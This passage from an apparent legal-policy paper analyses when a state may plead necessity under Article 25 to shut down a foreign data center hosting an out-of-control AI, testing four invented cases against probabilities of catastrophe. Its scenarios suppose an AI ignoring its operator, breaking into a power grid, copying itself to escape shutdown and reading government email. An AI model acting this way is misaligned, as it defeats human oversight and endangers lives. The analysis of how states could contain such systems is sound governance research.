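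A fixed limit also gives the host state only partial protection, because a powerful state can accept the limit but deny that it did serious harm, and often no court will be able to contradict it. The limit does narrow the dispute, though. The two states would argue about how many hospitals lost their records and for how long, which outsiders can check, rather than how bad an event that never happened would have been.

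### Lives, services and probabilities

If a tribunal does weigh the two states' interests, it has to compare things as different as deaths and unpaid benefits. Sloane doubts that states agree on how to compare interests that have no common measure, but a tribunal can sometimes decide without such agreement. A catastrophe that killed a large part of State A's population would almost certainly also close many of its hospitals and stop its benefit payments. State A would lose everything that State H lost, plus many lives, so a tribunal could tell which loss was greater without deciding how many missed payments equal a death.

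The comparison is also easy when a state sacrifices lives to protect property. If State A shut down the data center to save its banks, and State H's patients died, State A would struggle to find any legal system that ranked its interest first. Comparing one service with another is much harder. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a month without banking in one country is worse than two weeks without hospital records in another. In a case that close, State A could not show that its interest outweighed all others.

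A fair comparison should give less weight to a danger that might not have materialized. By the time of the trial, State H's patients are dead, whether or not the catastrophe would have happened, while the million deaths remain a prediction. State A will object that discounting for uncertainty counts the same doubt against it twice, because it must already have proved the danger to the standard that paragraph 1(a) requires. But that standard does not require certainty, so meeting it still leaves some doubt to weigh.

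The discount can change the result for small dangers but hardly matters for catastrophes. If an AI system had a 40 percent chance of killing 200 people, the expected number of deaths would be 80, fewer than the 90 in State H. With a million lives at risk, the expected deaths exceed 90 as long as the chance of catastrophe is above 0.009 percent, or about 1 in 11,000. A tribunal that relied on expected deaths alone would find for State A almost every time. On the balancing reading, State H's main protection is that State A has to prove the peril before any weighing begins.

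The shutdown might also fail. Arimatsu and Schmitt report no agreed figure for how likely an operation must be to succeed. They reject a requirement of certainty, which would make the plea useless, but they also think a mere chance of success is not enough. They would ask what a reasonable state would do in the circumstances. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, and the AI system may already have copied itself elsewhere, so the shutdown has only a 30 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise occur. The expected number of lives saved falls from 500,000 to 150,000. That is still a large number, but the chance that the shutdown would prevent a catastrophe is only 15 percent. In the other 85 percent of cases, State H's hospitals lose their records even though either no catastrophe was coming or the shutdown fails to stop it.

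State H's loss is also somewhat uncertain when State A has to decide, since State A may not know which hospitals have backups. State A is comparing two estimates, and it had more reason to study the danger to others than the harm to State H.

### Who does the weighing

State A decides for itself on the day of the shutdown whether necessity justifies it. That decision is open to review afterward because necessity, as Sloane puts it, is self-judging only before the act. In paragraph 17, the International Law Commission asked for an assessment "not merely from the point of view of the acting State". The words "not merely" suggest that State A's view carries some weight, but a tribunal must form its own view. The Danube judgment leads to the same result, since it held that the acting state is not the sole judge of its plea.

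Sloane discusses whether Article 25 is a rule for judges or for governments, and the answer affects which reading works better. A tribunal with months to hear experts could compare the interests carefully, but an official with an hour to decide needs something simpler, such as an instruction not to cut off hospitals that have no backup. If governments were told that the limit is fixed but a tribunal forgave a state that crossed it to prevent something terrible, the next government would read the judgment and take it into account, as Sloane's general point about such rules implies.

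Schaller proposes that states agree in advance on procedures for cyber emergencies of this kind. Such procedures would help on either reading. If State A had to write down before the shutdown what it expected State H to lose, and why it thought the danger was worse, a tribunal could check whether State A had made an honest comparison or invented one afterwards.

Some facts will stay in doubt, and State A bears the burden of proof. On the fixed-limit reading, that doubt could defeat the plea, because Arimatsu and Schmitt would treat a doubtful impairment as serious. On the balancing reading, it might not matter. Even if State H had lost 900 patients instead of 90, a million deaths would outweigh them, and the case would depend on how well State A had proved that the million deaths were coming.

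## Four cases put through the test

The four cases below are invented. State H has 10 million people, and an AI system in one of its data centers is out of control. The system may be about to attack the power and water supplies of State A, and a successful attack would kill a million people there. State H is not in danger, so its losses are the same whichever baseline a tribunal uses. State A shuts the system down remotely and pleads necessity.

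The interest State A is protecting is clearly essential in every case. Its evidence could be weak or strong:

- **5 percent.** The figure is an average of expert guesses about AI systems of this kind. Nobody has seen this one do anything dangerous.
- **50 percent.** Logs show that the system is ignoring its operator and breaking into State A's power grid. Engineers are evenly split on whether it will get far enough to do serious damage.
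- **Near certain.** The system already controls much of the grid, and State A has found the instructions for an attack on Friday.

At 5 percent, the plea fails in all four cases. An average of guesses does not establish a peril, so a tribunal would not go on to weigh State H's losses. At 50 percent, State A would probably establish a peril, because the break-in is already under way even though its outcome is uncertain.

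### How separate AI hardware is from public services

Large AI models run on specialized chips called accelerators, and a big data center may hold tens of thousands of them. A rack of the newest ones can draw more than 100 kilowatts, over ten times as much as an ordinary server rack, and needs liquid cooling. Operators therefore tend to put these racks in their own rooms or buildings. Staff can usually switch off one rack and leave the next one running.

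But racks in the same building often share a grid connection, backup generators, a cooling plant and network links. When a strike started a fire at an Amazon data center in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, emergency crews cut all power to the facility, according to Outlook Business' *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel War, Regional Services Disrupted* (2026). At least 60 cloud services had problems. A state also cannot tell from the hardware what it is used for, since the same accelerators could run a dangerous AI system in the morning and analyze hospital scans in the afternoon.

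A cloud company can separate its customers much more precisely than an outsider can. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that billing records and basic technical data probably let cloud companies recognize large AI jobs and measure how much computing power they use. The company could then cut off only the customer running such a job. The paper's examples of systems a company might disable include an AI that spreads like a computer worm.

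The shutdown must be the only way to stop the AI system. An AI developer may have lost control of its model while the cloud company that rents it the machines can still close its account. Before State A breaks in, it has to ask the cloud company to act or ask State H to order the company to do so.

The company may well be foreign. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, using public information through the third quarter of 2024. Private, public and mixed ownership were about equally common. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which made up 48 percent of the total investment. Among projects described as having AI uses, the figures were 27 percent and 56 percent. Companies from the host country operated projects worth only 11 percent of the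 investment. These are rough estimates, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects, worth 36 percent of the investment.

The researchers recorded what each project was for, such as government or health care, but not how many projects combined those uses with AI. The review is therefore more useful for identifying whom State A should call than for estimating how often hospital and AI systems share a building.

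International law lets a state regulate its own companies abroad. If State A is the United States and an American company runs the data center, State A may be able to order the company to stop the system. Richardson and colleagues caution that such a legal claim does not guarantee control, which also depends on the company's cooperation and agreements with the host country.

If State A is not the United States, it may have to ask Washington for help. Arimatsu and Schmitt report that most of the Tallinn experts thought a state could not plead necessity while another state was willing and able to deal with the danger lawfully. A minority would have considered only what the threatened state could do by itself. In the four cases, State A has asked everyone who might have helped, and nobody could.

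### A campus used only for AI

The first data center is a campus full of accelerators that hosts no public services. State A stops the machines for 30 days. If the company that owns them earns $10 million a day, it loses $300 million. If State H produces $300 billion a year, that is 0.1 percent of its annual output, so the loss is serious for the company but not for State H.

The campus is connected to everyone else only through the power grid. A large AI campus can use a gigawatt of electricity. If State H uses 6 gigawatts on average, shutting down the campus could remove one-sixth of its demand in seconds, and a grid can become unstable when demand falls that fast. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost at once, and the grid lost about 1.5 gigawatts of demand. Operators kept the grid stable, but it serves much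 of the eastern half of North America, and State H's grid could be far smaller. If the shutdown caused a national blackout, State A would be responsible for hospitals losing power. It can largely avoid this risk by shutting down the machines in stages.

If the power stays on, State H suffers no serious impairment, and the fixed-limit and balancing readings give the same result. The plea probably succeeds if the attack is 50 percent likely and should succeed if it is nearly certain.

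The plea still fails at 5 percent because Article 25 does not lower the standard of proof when the harm to the other state is small. This may seem too strict, since the shutdown costs $300 million, State A could offer to pay, and the expected toll of doing nothing is 50,000 deaths. But if the standard were lower in such cases, a government could shut down a rival country's AI companies whenever its own experts were worried, as long as it paid compensation afterwards.

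State A would have a better argument if logs supported the 5 percent figure, for example if the system was attacking the grid every day and engineers thought that one of these attacks had a 5 percent chance of succeeding. A tribunal could reasonably decide that case either way.

### A shared cloud site that carries bank payments

The second data center is a commercial cloud site. State H's banks use it to process 40 percent of the country's card payments, and they can move this work to another site in six hours.

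If people in State H make 10 million card payments a day, and half of them fall within the six hours, the shutdown stops 2 million of those 5 million payments. Most of the affected customers pay in cash, use a card from another bank or come back later. An outage in the middle of the night would stop far fewer payments. The harm is inconvenience, so on either reading the plea again probably succeeds at 50 percent and should succeed at near certainty.

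Real outages give this some support. After the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers, Fortune (2026) described the disruption as localized and limited, although The National (2026) reported that Amazon acknowledged the damage had affected services used by banks and government bodies.

But the six hours are the banks' plan, and such plans can fail. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the second site does not work and payments stop for two weeks, or 336 hours. The average outage is then 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 336 = 39 hours, but a tribunal would judge the actual outage, which would last either six hours, which is not serious, or two weeks, which probably is. On the fixed-limit reading, State A therefore runs a 10 percent risk of losing its plea, however sure it is about the AI system. On the balancing reading, the plea would probably succeed even after a two-week outage, because a million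 deaths are so much worse.

To show that nobody else could stop the AI system, State A has to explain why the cloud company could not close the customer's account. The most likely explanation is that the system has taken over the company's management tools. In that case it may also have reached the banks' servers, and moving the banks' programs to the second site could move the AI system with them. If it did, State A would have to shut down the second site too, and the country would lose 40 percent of its card payments for much longer than six hours.

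State A may not know the payments are there. The Intercept (2026) reported that it was unclear from outside whether the Amazon sites that Iran hit served military users, civilian users or both.

### A government data center without backup

The third data center belongs to State H's government, which also rents space in it to an AI company. It holds the country's hospital records and pension system. Neither has a backup, and both are down for 30 days.

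Suppose the hospitals treat 60,000 patients over 65 in that time. If there were one extra death for every 200 of them, half the rate in the study of ransomware attacks on American hospitals, 300 more would die. This figure is rough because staff may get better at working on paper over the month.

State H also pays 2 million pensioners monthly, so a 30-day outage will nearly always include a payday. If one in ten has no savings, 200,000 people will have nothing to live on until the government finds another way to pay them.

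Both losses are serious. On the fixed-limit reading, the plea fails whether the attack is 50 percent likely or nearly certain, because better evidence of the danger does not reduce the harm in State H. State A also could not keep the machines off by arguing that turning them back on would be too burdensome. The International Law Commission notes that proportionality does not limit the duty to stop a continuing wrongful act, though it does limit the duty to restore what the act destroyed.

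On the balancing reading, the plea can succeed at both levels of probability. The expected number of deaths in State A is 500,000 at 50 percent and close to a million near certainty, compared with 300 in State H.

The probability matters more when the attack is smaller. Because State H is innocent, a tribunal might require State A to prevent at least ten expected deaths for each one it causes. State A would then need to prevent 3,000 expected deaths. Stopping an attack that would kill 5,000 people meets that standard if the attack is nearly certain, but at 50 percent it prevents only 2,500 expected deaths, and State A loses. If the attack would kill more than 6,000 people, State A meets the standard even at 50 percent.

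### Networks in many countries at once

In the last case, the AI system has copied itself to data centers in 60 countries, including State H, and nobody has a full list of the machines. State A disrupts the internet worldwide for ten days to stop the copies from working together.

Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers the side effects of shutting down the internet. Financial systems, public safety, traffic control, military functions and the control systems of critical infrastructure all depend on it. Vermeer expects an unprepared shutdown to cause massive economic harm, and significant harm to people's well-being, depending on which functions fail and for how long. People would also have to organize the removal of the AI system without the internet.

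The other measures in the paper have worse or less predictable side effects. Nuclear explosions at high altitude would send out a pulse that damages electronics, but they could also wreck power grids and look like the start of a nuclear war. They would also be a use of force, which Article 25 does not cover. Specialized AI programs that hunt down the copies could themselves get out of control. Arimatsu and Schmitt recall that NotPetya, ordinary malware that Russia used against Ukraine in 2017, spread far beyond its intended targets.

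State A also needs more evidence than in the other cases. It has to show both that the system is dangerous and that nothing narrower than a worldwide measure would stop it, and it has to persuade dozens of governments at once. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. It reports that establishing who was behind the attack emerged as a key need in shaping other countries' responses.

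Nobody knows how many people a ten-day shutdown would kill, but an invented figure can illustrate the scale. About 170,000 people die worldwide on a normal day. A 5 percent rise would mean 8,500 extra deaths a day, or 85,000 over the ten days. State H's share, by population, would be about 100. That is fewer than in the hospital case, and a country with good offline systems might lose hardly anyone. But a tribunal would also have to consider the international community as a whole, and harm on this scale would seriously impair its essential interests. On the fixed-limit reading, State A therefore loses at every probability, even against countries that suffered relatively little harm.

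State A may also fail the test under the balancing reading. Suppose the shutdown has a 30 percent chance of preventing an attack that would otherwise happen.

- At 5 percent, it prevents 15,000 expected deaths, fewer than it causes.
- At 50 percent, it prevents 150,000, less than twice as many as it causes.
- Near certainty, it prevents about 300,000, or three and a half times as many.

A tribunal that wanted a wide margin would reject the plea at all three levels. For the plea to succeed, the threatened catastrophe would have to be much larger, such as one that would kill 100 million people. Many of the 60 countries would then probably be in danger themselves and have good reason to consent.

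The result changes if State A can find the copies. If they are all on 20 campuses used only for AI, State A can shut down those campuses and leave the internet alone. It still has to make its case to 20 governments, but each loses about as much as State H did in the first case.

### What State A could do differently

State A's conduct matters most in the case of the government data center, where it can make an otherwise losing plea succeed. Suppose it is Monday and State A has found the instructions for Friday's attack.

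State A could warn State H immediately. By Thursday, State H's engineers might copy the hospital records to rented servers and check that they had not also copied the AI system. State A would then shut down the data center on Thursday night, and hospitals would lose their records for one day instead of 30. If the deaths were spread evenly over the month, about 10 patients would die instead of 300. State H could also ask the banks to repeat last month's pension payments. Some payments would be wrong, but most pensioners would be paid. State H's claim of serious impairment would be much weaker, and State A might win even on the fixed-limit reading.

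However, a warning can be dangerous, because someone might leak it or the AI system might read it in the government's email and attack early. If the warning made a successful attack 1 percentage point more likely, an expected 10,000 more people would die, while the warning would save 290 patients. State A would have a good reason to keep quiet if it had evidence that the system could intercept messages, but even then it could send its ambassador to speak to State H's prime minister in person. If it had no such evidence, a tribunal should ask why it let four days go by without telling anyone.

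State A could also cut off only the AI racks. It must choose this less harmful method if it would work about as well as shutting down the whole building. Suppose cutting off the racks has an 85 percent chance of stopping the attack and shutting down the whole building has a 95 percent chance. With a million lives at stake, cutting off only the racks would mean 100,000 more expected deaths, so State A could argue that the two methods are not equivalent. On the balancing reading, it could probably shut down the whole building. On the fixed-limit reading, the effect on the hospitals rules that out, and State A may use only the less reliable method.

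If there is time, State A can avoid this choice by cutting off the racks first, watching for a few hours and shutting down the rest only if the system is still active. Even if it ends up closing the whole building, it will have much better evidence that it had to.

### Public services as a shield

State H's patients are in danger partly because their government put hospital records in the same building as a powerful AI system. Governments and companies usually share sites for ordinary reasons, such as the cost of land and the difficulty of getting a large power connection. Even armed forces share sites. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that Ukraine's battlefield management system runs on a public cloud and that Amazon hosts the American military's Maven system.

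But a government could also do it deliberately. Suppose State A publicly threatens to shut down State H's AI company, and a month later State H moves the only copy of its hospital records into the company's data center.

On the fixed-limit reading, this could work, because paragraph 1(b) makes no exception for a host that put its own services at risk, and the rule on contribution applies only to the state pleading necessity. On the balancing reading, a tribunal could give less weight to State H's claim of innocence, but should not give less weight to the patients, who had no say in where the government kept their records.

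The law of war takes a similar approach to human shields. An army may not use civilians to protect a military target, but if it does, the attacker must still take those civilians into account. Governments must also keep military targets away from civilians as far as feasible. No comparable rule requires a government to keep AI systems away from its hospital records.

State H's choice might still count against it in two ways. First, if State A's plea fails and it owes reparation, Article 39 lets a tribunal take into account any willful or negligent contribution by State H to its own losses. A tribunal that blamed State H for half of a $500 million loss might award it only $250 million. Second, if State H could have stopped the attack but chose to protect the system, State A may be able to justify its action as a countermeasure, a separate defence that requires proportionality but is not subject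 to paragraph 1(b).

State A would have to prove that State H meant to create a shield, and a suspicious date is not much evidence. A better test is whether State H kept a working copy of the records somewhere else. A copy would defeat the purpose of a shield, which works only if the records exist nowhere else. But a government that shared the building to save money would have every reason to keep a copy, since it costs very little compared with an AI data center.

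### The results

The table assumes an attack that would kill a million people in State A, and a shutdown without warning or stages.

| Case | Reading | 5 percent | 50 percent | Near certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only campus | Both | Fails | Probably succeeds | Succeeds |
| Shared cloud site, payments back in six hours | Both | Fails | Probably succeeds | Succeeds |
| Hospital records and pensions down for 30 days | Fixed-limit | Fails | Fails | Fails |
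| | Balancing | Fails | Probably succeeds | Succeeds |
| Worldwide internet shutdown | Fixed-limit | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| | Balancing | Fails | Probably fails | Probably fails |
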